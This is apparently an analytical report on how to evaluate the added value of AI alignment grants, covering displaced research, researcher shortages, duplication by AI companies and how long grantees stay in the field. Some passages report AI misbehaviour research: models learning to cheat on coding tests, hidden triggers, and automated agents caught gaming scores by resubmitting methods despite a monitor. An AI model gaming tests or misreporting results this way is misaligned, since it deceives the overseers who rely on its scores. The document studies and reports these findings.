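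An evaluator could use these records to list the researchers who received alignment grants, find their papers from the following three years and count how many name the funder. That would give an omission rate for alignment, which would be more useful than one from Australian medicine or Dutch climate research.

The evaluator could also look up who wrote the 804 papers from 2026 that have no link in the tracker. Suppose 200 of those papers had an author with an earlier alignment grant (an invented figure). The share of all 2026 papers with some tie to dedicated funding would rise from 16% to 37%. An earlier grant wouldn't prove that the funder caused the later paper, but it would show whose careers are worth examining. This search would miss many people paid through grants to organisations, because those records often don't name the staff.

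Trace has its own errors. AI systems assigned most of the labels for each grant's purpose, and some totals are Manifund's guesses for funders that don't publish their giving. An evaluator should leave out those guesses because they can't be matched to a researcher. Trace also has no records of rejected applications, so it can't replace a funder's own files.

The biggest gap for university research may be government money. Manifund's list of sources includes the UK's AI Security Institute but not NSF. An American professor whose safety research depends on an NSF grant could therefore be missing from Trace and have no link in the tracker, even if the grant came from NSF's own call for safety research.

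## Finding out what researchers gave up to do funded work

New alignment research can add little overall if it displaces valuable work, so the ledger for the Alignment Project subtracted 10 researcher-years, a made-up figure. To replace it with an estimate, an evaluator has to find out what each team stopped doing and how valuable that work was.

### Where the time comes from

| Without the grant, the researcher would have... | What the grant costs | Value to an alignment funder |
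| --- | --- | --- |
| done other alignment research | The other alignment project | Only the difference between the two projects |
| worked on making AI more capable | Some progress in capabilities | The full value of the new work, or more if the funder wants capabilities to advance more slowly |
| worked in another science | Papers on, say, medical imaging | The full value, but science as a whole gains less |
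| taught more | Students' time with a teacher | Nearly the full value, unless the course was on alignment |
| taken a job in industry | Product work, or a company's own safety research | High in the first case and perhaps nothing in the second |
| left research | Whatever she would have done instead | Usually the full value |

Less research or teaching is lost when someone else takes over the work. When an engineer leaves an AI company for an alignment grant, the company will probably hire another engineer, so capabilities research loses only the difference between the two engineers' work. A funder who hopes to slow that research by hiring people away from it should therefore expect a small effect. A university can likewise find someone else to teach a course. But when a professor abandons a half-finished study, nobody is hired to finish it, so research that people chose for themselves is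 more likely to be lost.

### A portfolio of ten papers a year

An evaluator can look for abandoned research in the group's own record:

1. List every paper the group released in the three years before the award and the three years after it, dated by the first public draft.
2. List the group's students and postdocs for the same years, with each person's main topic.
3. Sort both lists by question and method, ignoring labels, and note which topics shrank.
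4. Do the same for rejected applicants who started with a similar mix of topics, and subtract their changes from the winner's.

Mei, a hypothetical professor, publishes ten papers a year and wins a grant for control evaluations. The table shows her papers per year, and the average for similar groups whose applications failed:

| Topic | Mei before | Mei after | Rejected before | Rejected after | Difference in change |
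| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control evaluations | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | +3 |
| Interpretability | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Faster training of language models | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| Robotics | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Mei can report 12 papers on control evaluations over three years, or four a year. The rejected groups also wrote some without the grant, so the grant added only three a year. It also led to two fewer interpretability papers a year, so alignment gained one paper a year, or three in total rather than 12.

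The comparison also changes the estimates for the other topics. From her own record alone, Mei seems to have given up one paper a year on faster training. But similar groups were moving into that subject, so the grant probably kept her from writing two a year. Robotics work was shrinking everywhere, though less in her group than in the others.

For a single professor, most of the change could be chance. Mei's interpretability papers fell from nine over three years to three over the next three. If papers appear at random at a steady rate, the standard deviation of that change is about √(9 + 3), or 3.5 papers, so a fall of six is not very surprising. The same average fall across 60 grantees would be hard to explain by chance.

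The evaluator can use the list of people to find research that was given up but that the papers don't show. Suppose Mei keeps all her old projects at full size and hires two postdocs for the control evaluations. The postdocs would have done something else, so the evaluator should ask what other offers they had. Student topics also change sooner than publications do. Papers from the first year after an award mostly report work that began before it, so the evaluator should check whether the result changes when that year is left out.

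Teaching, peer review and advice to companies don't appear in either list, though course records can fill part of the gap.

### What two economists might have written

The Alignment Project's grant to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris seems to take time away from economics. According to the AI Security Institute, part of their project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates. To value the grant, an evaluator would need to know what Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues would have studied instead.

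The evaluator should first ask whose time the grant pays for. Bergemann and Morris hold named chairs at Yale and MIT, and their universities presumably pay most of their salaries. If the grant mainly pays for postdocs and students, most of what is given up is the work they would have done without it. One might have written a thesis on auctions, and another might have joined a technology company.

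The professors' own time still matters, but the paper they give up is probably weaker than an average Bergemann and Morris paper, because people with more ideas than time tend to drop the idea they like least. In a hypothetical case, they would have written four papers on markets over the next two years, but instead write three and one on alignment. The loss to economics is the weakest of the four, and they or someone else may still write it later.

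They may also have already been planning to write about AI. If the dropped paper had been about how a company should design an AI system that negotiates with customers, it might have helped alignment too. Drafts, seminar titles and grant applications from before July 2025 would help show what they had planned. A count of published papers would help less, because theorists publish few papers and economics journals can take years to print them.

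### The cost of changing field

The value of redirected effort also depends on how good people are at their new subject. Hill and colleagues studied this in *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), using millions of papers and patents. They scored each paper by comparing the journals in its reference list with the journals its author had cited before, from 0 for the same mix of journals to 1 for no overlap.

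About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those furthest from it. This gap appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

Researchers may change field because their old work was going badly, in which case their next papers might have done poorly even if they had stayed. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that pushed or pulled researchers into new areas, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and found a penalty there too. The pandemic is a useful comparison for alignment calls because it drew many people into an urgent subject at once.

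The penalty may be smaller for alignment than these figures suggest. Citations partly reflect reputation, which newcomers lack. The measure also depends on journals, while alignment researchers often cite preprints and blog posts. An economist may be useful because few alignment researchers know her methods. The 7% and 2% are the chances of producing a highly cited paper at the two extremes, so they don't show that a newcomer's hour is worth two sevenths of an insider's.

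An evaluator can combine the penalty with the cost of the displaced work:

*net gain per researcher-year = q − v*

*q* is the value of the funded year and *v* is the value of what the researcher would have done instead. Both are measured against a year of good alignment research, which counts as 1. With invented values:

| Researcher | *q* | *v* | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced alignment researcher with other alignment funding | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
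| Machine-learning researcher from a neighbouring topic | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Economist or physicist | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Experienced alignment researcher about to leave research | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The economist does half as much for alignment per year as the experienced researcher with other funding, yet paying her adds four times as much. Her *q* would have to fall below 0.2 before the order reversed. A funder that chose grantees only by the expected quality of their papers would therefore miss some of the best opportunities. (The table ignores the price of inducing a change of topic, which could make the economist a worse buy.)

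### When few people can do the work

We have assumed so far that each grant buys a known amount of research time. If few people can do the work, additional money may raise their pay rather than buy more of their time.

Suppose a 1% rise in pay attracts ε% more researchers. Total spending then rises by about (1 + ε)%, of which ε buys more people and the rest goes to higher pay:

*share of new money that buys more researchers = ε / (1 + ε)*

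Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each cost £100,000 a year, and funders add £1 million. If ε is 0.25, the field gains about two researchers and everyone's pay rises by about 8%. If ε is 4, it gains about eight researchers and pay rises by about 2%. An evaluator who divided £1 million by £100,000 would report ten new researchers in both cases.

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used survey data to show that US government research spending significantly raised scientists' wages, especially in fields tied to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending is salaries, and the supply of research workers responds little to pay. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the policy's effectiveness may be 30 to 50% too high. On that basis, a programme credited with 100 researcher-years would have bought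 between 67 and 77.

*Rerouting the Pork Barrel* points out that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get these raises. That makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation. Goolsbee also argued that the higher wages directly crowd out private research, because companies without government money have to pay their scientists more too.

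Alignment calls are much too small to set the pay of machine-learning researchers in general. An alignment group that needs a capable programmer can recruit from a large market, so Goolsbee's result probably applies only weakly to hiring programmers. It applies better to people who can already lead alignment projects. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said a shortage of senior people who can supervise others held organisations back even when they had funding. The interviews collected impressions from a small group and did not measure the shortage.

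When a shortage of those senior people limits research, a grant may just move them between employers. For example, a non-profit might use a grant to hire a team leader from another alignment group, which then hires a replacement from a third. The field gains a researcher only if this chain ends with someone from outside the field. If it ends with an unfilled post, the grant has only changed where people work and perhaps what they earn. An evaluator can follow the chain by asking each new hire's former employer who, if anyone, filled the post.

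Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, gave some evidence that projects ready to fund were scarce before its 2025 call. He wrote that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found. But he also said that the main limit on Open Philanthropy's spending was having too few grantmakers. A small team may overlook good projects, and some researchers write a proposal only when a funder asks for one. The Alignment Project later shortlisted 101 proposals from its call, though they still needed work.

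The shortage of researchers should ease with time, because higher pay and more funded places attract new people, though they take several years to train. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Fieldhouse and Mertens studied changes in the research budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War. They found that more non-defence research spending raised innovation and, in the long run, business productivity, with implied returns of 140 to 210%. This is consistent with Goolsbee's findings, because his clearest wage effects were in defence-related fields, and because spending can raise wages at first and still raise productivity later. A 2026 working paper from the US Congressional Budget Office accounts for the growth in supply directly: one of its two methods values federal research by how much it increases the number and education of researchers, according to Conversable Economist's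 *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off?* (2026).

Funding growth that stops suddenly can waste some of that training. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health doubled between 1998 and 2003, and its growth then slowed, which caused serious adjustment problems in the biomedical job market. A large alignment call with no second round could cause similar problems, on a smaller scale, for students who chose their thesis topics because of it.

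### How many researchers there are and where they came from

A count from September 2025 found about 620 full-time equivalents working on technical AI safety at 68 active organisations, up from roughly 300 in 2022. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) It found about 500 more in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The compiler fitted an annual growth rate of 21% to the technical figures.

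These numbers are rough because the compiler used an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated their staff from their websites. One organisation appears twice in the technical list, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. Overall, the list probably undercounts researchers, since it includes only some university groups, and academics pointed out that many safety researchers don't work for organisations that use the label. The 999 safety papers accepted at two conferences in 2026 almost certainly had more than 620 authors.

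The number of newcomers is growing faster than the number of people who could supervise them. An April 2026 overview projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year. If all 620 technical researchers supervised fellows, each would have three or four. The number of different people is somewhat lower, because some do more than one fellowship. Among 647 participants and alumni of nine programmes, 21.5% had done at least one other.

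Only 12.4% of those people had done another fellowship first, so most had not come from an earlier stage of the same training system. This figure doesn't show whether they left a physics department, an AI company or an alignment group, and no public count seems to record previous jobs across the field.

Better data on origins come from one small cohort. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, asked the programme's 63 scholars what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS didn't exist:

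| Most likely alternative | Share of scholars |
| --- | --- |
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

Other scholars, up to 37%, would have done alignment research anyway, so MATS gave them mentoring and perhaps speed but did not add a new researcher. The technology workers are closer to a full gain for alignment. One scholar named the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme, as the alternative, and said they would have done doctoral research if neither programme had been available. Closing MATS alone would therefore have made little difference to the field in this case, but closing both programmes might have left it with one fewer researcher for the winter.

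The scholars answered after winning a place, and their answers concern a fellowship rather than a funding call. Fellows are also younger than most grant leaders. Almost half were students, who can change direction before they have a laboratory or research programme to give up.

Money did not seem to hold many people back from joining MATS. In an earlier survey of alumni, 35% said they would have taken part without any stipend, and the average alumnus would have accepted $13.50 an hour. MATS then cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it take about 18 more scholars. The survey couldn't include people who had stayed away because the pay was too low. MATS heard of one person whom the new rate had deterred.

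The programme's largest loss to alignment research may have been its mentors' time. Of the mentors who answered, 74% said that mentoring took time from the same projects they pursued outside MATS, and 95% said that one more scholar would slow their own work. Suppose a mentor gives up a quarter of a year of research, worth 0.25 on the earlier scale, to supervise four scholars for the same three months. If each scholar's three months are worth 0.1 and half of that value would have been produced without MATS, the scholars together add 0.2, and the field has a net loss of 0.05 over that winter. The programme would then be worthwhile only if the scholars' later work made up for the loss.

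## Checking whether AI companies would have done the same research

A grant can lead a researcher to do a project and still add little to the field, because a frontier lab might have published the same result a few months later. Suppose Ines uses her grant to develop a training method that makes language models less sycophantic. She would have stayed in medical imaging without the money, so the method counts as entirely new research if we look only at her work. But if a team at an AI company was already working on the same idea, the grant only made the method available a little sooner.

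For a result that the recipient would not have produced without the grant, the share of its value that the grant really added is

*share added = (1 − p) + p × v × L*

Let *p* be the probability that a company would have published an equivalent result, *L* the number of years later it would have done so, and *v* the value of getting results a year sooner, as in the Alignment Project ledger. With invented values of 0.3 for *p*, 1.5 years for *L* and 0.1 for *v*, Ines's grant added about 75% of the method's value: 0.7 for the chance that no company would have published an equivalent, plus 0.045 (0.3 × 1.5 × 0.1) for the chance that one would have published it later. Unless *v* is large, *p* matters much more than *L*.

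### Signs of duplication

Nobody can observe *p*, but an evaluator can collect several kinds of evidence about it:

| Evidence | Suggests duplication | Suggests complementary work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic overlap | A company paper asks the same question with similar methods | Companies publish nothing close to it |
| Lag between matching results | Weeks or months | Years |
| Citations in each direction | Each paper cites the other only as parallel work | One paper uses the other's method or data |
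| Joint authorship | Separate teams reach the same result | Company staff and grantees combine different skills |
| System cards (companies' reports on how they tested a new model) | The company uses its own equivalent test | The company uses the grantee's test |

Evaluators can use topic similarity scores to find pairs of papers that may match, then ask experts to judge whether someone who had read one paper would still learn something from the other.

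Publication dates can hide duplicated research or make dependent work look like duplication. A company team may drop its project when an academic paper appears, while another may start a project because of the paper. Dated code and research plans would help to tell these cases apart, but companies rarely share them. System cards can also mislead, since a company can borrow a method without crediting it, or run an academic test and ignore the result.

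### Two papers on inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two teams published the same technique in papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mostly outside the AI companies, at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The other team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), included Anthropic staff.

Inoculation prompting is a technique for handling flawed training data. A model trained on code that cheats to pass tests learns to cheat. To reduce this, developers add an instruction to cheat to each training example. The model can then treat the cheating as something it was told to do, so it is less likely to cheat as a general habit. When the developers remove the instruction after training, the model cheats less than it would have if they had trained it without the instruction.

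| | Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliations | Center on Long-Term Risk, two universities, the AI Security Institute | Anthropic and its fellowship, MATS, Constellation, Redwood Research |
| Funders thanked | Open Philanthropy, Foresight, Cooperative AI Foundation | None |
| Main models | GPT-4.1, through OpenAI's training service | Open models, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mixtral |
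| Problems tested | Broad misbehaviour after narrow training, hidden triggers, traits passed on through unrelated data | Cheating on coding tests, misleading correlations, sycophancy, toxic replies |
| Further contribution | Experiments on why the technique works | A way to choose the instruction |

The central idea is a clear duplicate by the measures above. The papers appeared less than a month apart, and each team cites the other's paper as concurrent work. Wichers and colleagues say they discovered that both teams were testing the same idea, and that Tan suggested the name. Tan and colleagues thank Samuel Marks, an Anthropic author of the other paper, for feedback. But because the teams were evidently in contact before publication and may have coordinated their releases, the short lag doesn't show how far apart the papers would have appeared without that contact.

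The grants still did more than bring the result forward by a few weeks. Wichers and colleagues point out that the other team did not measure whether inoculated models could still learn new skills, which was central to their own experiments. The grant-funded team covered hidden triggers, which the company team did not. Having two papers also makes it possible to check the results against each other. Both teams found that small changes of wording can make an instruction much less effective. In one experiment on sycophancy, replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if" had this effect. Both also found that a prompt can sometimes bring the unwanted behaviour back.

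The effect of removing all alignment grants is harder to estimate. One of the authors on the company side worked at Redwood Research, which had received millions from Open Philanthropy. Both teams also drew on an earlier 2025 study, which Tan and his co-author Niels Warncke had helped write, of models that misbehave broadly after training on insecure code. That study found that the problem shrank when the training data presented the insecure code as educational, which Tan and colleagues now explain as a form of inoculation. If grants paid for the earlier study, Anthropic's researchers might not have had the idea in 2025 without them either. If only Tan's grants had been cancelled, the field would probably have lost little beyond the extra experiments.

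One pair isn't enough to estimate *p* for a whole call, and this one is easy to find because both teams wrote about the coincidence. An evaluator should start with a random sample of funded papers and search for a company match for each.

### What companies publish and what they leave out

It is reasonable to expect duplication, because companies have the newest models, far more computing power than a university, and customers who dislike a chatbot that lies or obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Some sceptics of safety funding argue that companies would have studied interpretability anyway, because customers don't want to depend on a system nobody understands.

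Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes one broad area, adjusting models by optimising their outputs, as the work of post-training teams at most laboratories. It estimates that the area occupies more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense". That is close to the 620 people in the earlier count of technical safety staff, although many of the 500 presumably spend their time on ordinary product quality. Grants for general research in this area seem especially likely to duplicate what companies already do.

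But the review's funding labels need checking. Arb Research lists inoculation prompting as funded by "most of the industry", while Tan and colleagues acknowledge three funders outside the industry in their paper on it. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the field, paid for the review.

Conference papers suggest less duplication. In the tracker of conference papers, Google DeepMind has authors on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together that is at most 232 papers, or about a tenth of the safety papers with available text. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107, and other organisations led the rest. But the tracker misses a lot of company research. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's 60-page system cards contain much of its public safety work, and a conference count would leave these out.

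The argument for complementary work depends on what companies neglect. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered what incentives the companies had to study each subject. They identified three likely gaps:

- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem;
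- multi-agent safety, which concerns risks from interactions between AI systems;
- safety by design, which looks for systems that are safe by construction, for example because of a formal proof.

The Alignment Project's grant to LawZero fits the last gap well, since the AI Security Institute describes Scientist AI as "safe-by-design". Bergemann and Morris's economic theory also looks unlike most company research. Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser is a less obvious example of work that companies would not have done, because any AI company would benefit greatly from a faster way to train models.

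Companies can take up a neglected research area during a three-year grant. By 2025, Anthropic's output in Arb Research's list included tests of lie detection on a set of dishonest models, which seems very similar to work on model organisms. Company research can overlap with theory too. The same review lists a new method of supervising AI through debate, by Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute. A funder that relied on the 2024 map today would probably overestimate how much of its portfolio was research that companies were ignoring.

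Outside researchers can also check companies' claims about their own products. Companies do some of this for each other, as when Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot. That is better than a company evaluating its own models, but both companies benefit from public confidence in AI, and either can decline to repeat the exercise. An independently funded group with access to a model can publish a bad result without needing a competitor to cooperate.

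The claim that companies suppress inconvenient findings is hard to test because the evidence would be unpublished. Google DeepMind published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into readable pieces, and said it would give research on them lower priority. But those results are much less embarrassing than evidence that a product is dangerous. A better test would be to count the flaws in companies' products that grantees reported before the companies did.

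Grants also fund the training of students. Companies now do some training too, through programmes such as the Anthropic Fellows Program, so an evaluator can't assume that all of this benefit is additional.

### Why companies help pay for outside research

OpenAI gives the fullest explanation for co-funding the Alignment Project. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that laboratories are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but that in many other kinds of useful inquiry "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". OpenAI wants outsiders to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas, partly in case today's main methods stop working as AI advances. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said in DSIT's announcement that the project "complements our internal alignment work".

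Anthropic says it is contributing computing to "advance critical research", according to a post reproduced by LatestLY. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the project would bring "greater focus" to understanding how AI systems work. Neither statement indicates what Anthropic would leave undone. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits for researchers to run control experiments and stress-test models. Because it sells cloud computing, the credits may cost it less than their face value and bring in future customers.

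These statements are weak evidence about *p*. A company gains goodwill by supporting independent research, and OpenAI may find it convenient if others take responsibility for theory, since Arb Research could find no public alignment agenda from the company. DIGIT reported that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant is less than 0.001% of that, so it is little evidence of how highly the company values the research.

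OpenAI's explanation is specific enough to check. The company says the fund covers subjects such as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography, so an evaluator can count how many alignment papers OpenAI publishes on those subjects over the next few years. If there are many, OpenAI's research overlapped with the fund's more than the company suggested. But a low count wouldn't show that OpenAI had chosen the fund because of its subjects. The company joined after reviewers had vetted the proposals, and it could have written a similar explanation for a different portfolio.

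Company involvement could also influence which research is chosen. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* suggested that heavy reliance on corporate partners could compromise independence. OpenAI says its money does not influence selection, but the project's advisory board includes Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, whom Transformer identifies as an OpenAI board member. Such advisers could warn a funder about projects that companies already have under way, although confidentiality may prevent this. They may also prefer subjects their companies care about.

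### When companies automate the work

Companies leave some research undone because they lack people. In the Anthropic study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". If AI systems can do the work, this shortage matters less and *p* rises.

The August 2026 study from Anthropic in which AI systems reduced ten kinds of alignment failure gives some idea of how far this has gone. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one failure at a time, such as deception, sycophancy or leaking private information. The agents worked in a loop:

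1. They read a shared survey of published research and the results of earlier attempts.
2. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
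5. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly reduced its general abilities.

A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. For every failure, the leading method beat the untrained model even on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

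For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year of experience, had written a paper on one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on a proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour for each agent, running five agents for that long would cost around $130 in model fees, while one researcher working the full eight hours earned $1,200. These figures exclude the cost of processors and the considerable work of choosing and validating the benchmarks.

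The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic also says the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best human proposal closed roughly two thirds of the gap. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison between agents and humans, and suggest that humans could refine the methods that agents find.

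A second experiment is more relevant to grants for research ideas. Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times starting from a human proposal and 30 times without one, and the results were similar. If that holds more widely, paying a researcher to suggest methods for a failure that already has good benchmarks may add very little. As an invented example, suppose automation raises *p* for Ines's sycophancy method from 0.3 to 0.8 and cuts *L* from 18 months to three, while *v* stays at 0.1. The share her grant adds then falls from 75% to 22%. The award may have looked sensible when the funder made it, because the change happened while she was working.

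The agents still depended on other people's research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once. Outside researchers may therefore contribute more by discovering a new failure, building a good test for it or publishing an unfamiliar method than by improving scores on an existing test. Companies might be able to automate those tasks too, but this study doesn't show it.

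It also doesn't cover research whose success is hard to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research is of this kind, and that automating it could produce systematic errors that neither humans nor AI systems notice. Developers might then believe they had aligned a model when they had not. Irving, a co-author, is chief scientist at the institute that runs the Alignment Project, so he has some interest in the conclusion, but the distinction between research that is easy to measure and research that is not is reasonable. An agent can check its sycophancy score within the hour, but it has no comparable score for whether an economic model of AI behaviour leaves out something important.

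Anthropic also has an interest here, because it sells the model that did the research. The blog version's title said that automated researchers could "reliably mitigate" alignment failures, while the paper's title limits the claim to well-characterised ones. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they measured general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. Through monitoring, they also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but they are a reason for someone outside the company to repeat the work.

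A company that can automate a project may not do it or publish it. Outsiders can use the same tools, since Anthropic released the code and the main experiments used open models small enough for many university groups to train. A grant might therefore buy much more research than it did two years ago, even as companies become more likely to duplicate that research. But grantees could not have run one of the experiments, which used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that only Anthropic had. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving that version and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

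## Following researchers after the grant ends

A funder who wants more alignment researchers, not just more papers, needs some grantees to keep working on alignment after the grant ends. If they all return to their old topics, the call has funded only a few years of research. If they stay, the grant also influences work that others fund later, which an evaluation ending with the final report misses.

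This staying on is called persistence. For each year *t* after the money ends,

*persistence in year t = Gₜ − Rₜ*

*Gₜ* is the share of grantees' papers that are about alignment, and *Rₜ* is the same share among comparable rejected applicants. The evaluator should calculate each person's share before averaging, because pooling everyone's papers would give a professor who publishes 20 papers a year as much weight as 20 students with one paper each.

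Here are invented figures for one call:

| Year | Grantees | Rejected applicants | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last year of the grant | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 1 year after | 57% | 35% | 22 points |
| 2 years after | 54% | 41% | 13 points |
| 3 years after | 52% | 46% | 6 points |
| 4 years after | 50% | 48% | 2 points |

Four years on, half of the grantees' papers are still about alignment, but the rejected applicants have almost caught up. By then, the grant makes little difference to who works on the subject, though a funder could easily report the grantees' figure alone as a success. As before, this comparison leaves out any effect of applying, since both groups applied.

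Researchers may still have funding after a grant ends. A study of the "Matthew effect" by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), a partnership of funders and universities, found that researchers who win funding early in their careers are more likely to win it again. The study covered more than 109,000 applications to six funders, according to Luxembourg's research funder, the FNR. If Ines wins a second alignment grant because the first one made her look credible, her continued work is partly an effect of the first grant, but it doesn't show that she would have stayed without pay. An evaluator should therefore report persistence separately for grantees who found more alignment money and those who didn't.

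### Late papers and missing people

Papers lag behind the work they describe, so most of a group's papers in the first year after a grant will report experiments that the grant paid for. Counting them would make almost any grant's effect look lasting. It is safer to date papers by their first public draft and start counting in the second year. Even then, some theory papers may have taken long enough to write that they report work done under the grant.

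Researchers who stop publishing are harder to assess, because they have no papers from which to calculate the share about alignment. Take an invented example of a call with 20 grantees. Three years after the money ends, 12 still publish, and on average half of their papers are about alignment. Five have joined AI companies, where they work on alignment full time and publish nothing, and three have left research.

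| How the evaluator treats the eight who don't publish | Grantees' share |
| --- | --- |
| Leaves them out | 50% |
| Counts all eight as zero | 30% |
| Counts the five at AI companies as 100% and the other three as zero | 55% |

The third figure is the closest to what the funder wants to know, but to get it the evaluator has to find out what the five people do at work. Job titles help only a little, because a "member of technical staff" at a frontier laboratory could be working on alignment or on making the model faster. The evaluator may have to ask.

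The evaluator has to treat rejected applicants the same way as winners. If winning a grant helps people get jobs at companies, leaving out everyone who stopped publishing removes more alignment researchers from the winners than from the rejected applicants, and the evaluator will underestimate persistence.

### Targeted grants in Switzerland and Norway

The most direct evidence on persistence comes from a study that RoRI announced in February 2026. Vincent Traag, Emer Brady and their colleagues studied grantees of the Swiss National Science Foundation and the Research Council of Norway. They compared researchers who won targeted grants, where the funder chose the subject, with those who won grants for subjects they chose themselves.

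Brady, Traag and colleagues, in *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, set out the method at a 2025 conference:

1. They sorted papers into topics according to which papers cite each other. The classification has over 4,000 topics, according to RoRI's *Portfolios*.
2. For each grant, they collected the lead researcher's papers from before and after the award.
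3. They calculated how much more or less likely the researcher had become to publish on each topic. Most people have few or no papers on most topics, so they used a statistical correction that keeps one stray paper from looking like a change of career.
4. They compared these changes with the changes among winners of non-targeted grants, because researchers drift between topics anyway.

The dataset at that stage held more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programmes and more than 80,000 from 70 others. It also included the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which the published Swiss and Norwegian comparison leaves out, so the final sample is presumably smaller.

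RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports "no clear evidence" that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than other grants did. Changes were gradual and of similar size in both groups. RoRI's summary gives neither the size of the difference nor a margin of error, so "no clear evidence" could mean that the difference is close to zero or that the estimate was too imprecise to detect a difference large enough to matter.

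The press report in Science|Business went further and said that targeted calls "don't shift what scientists study in the longer-term". That doesn't quite follow from the study. The comparison group also had grants, so the study can't show what either group would have done without money. Researchers can also change topics by the same amount in different directions, only some of which lead toward the funder's topic.

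The result also depends on which papers one looks at. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the researchers' whole output changed much less. A professor might publish ten papers a year, one of them on alignment and paid for by the grant. If she keeps writing one alignment paper a year for the rest of her career, nine tenths of her output will look the same as before. For a small field, that one paper a year could still be a valuable gain.

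This may explain part of the disagreement with Madsen and Nielsen, who found larger changes under thematic grants. In an earlier version of their study, they counted only papers from the grant period that researchers had credited to the grant. The two studies mostly agree on what happens after the grant ends, since the British grantees tended to return to their old interests. Madsen and Nielsen also found no evidence that thematic grants widened anyone's range of topics.

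RoRI warns against concluding that targeted funding doesn't work. The analysis covered only publications, so it would miss patents, contracts and advice to governments. The programmes also differed widely in their aims and design, and an average over all of them could hide the effect of a narrow call that changed people's careers.

In Myers's study of NIH's targeted calls, the winners shifted toward the topic, but the shift faded after four to five years. A standard NIH grant often lasts about that long, so the simplest reading is that people worked on the topic while they had money for it. They may also have answered the question and moved on, which a funder might be happy with.

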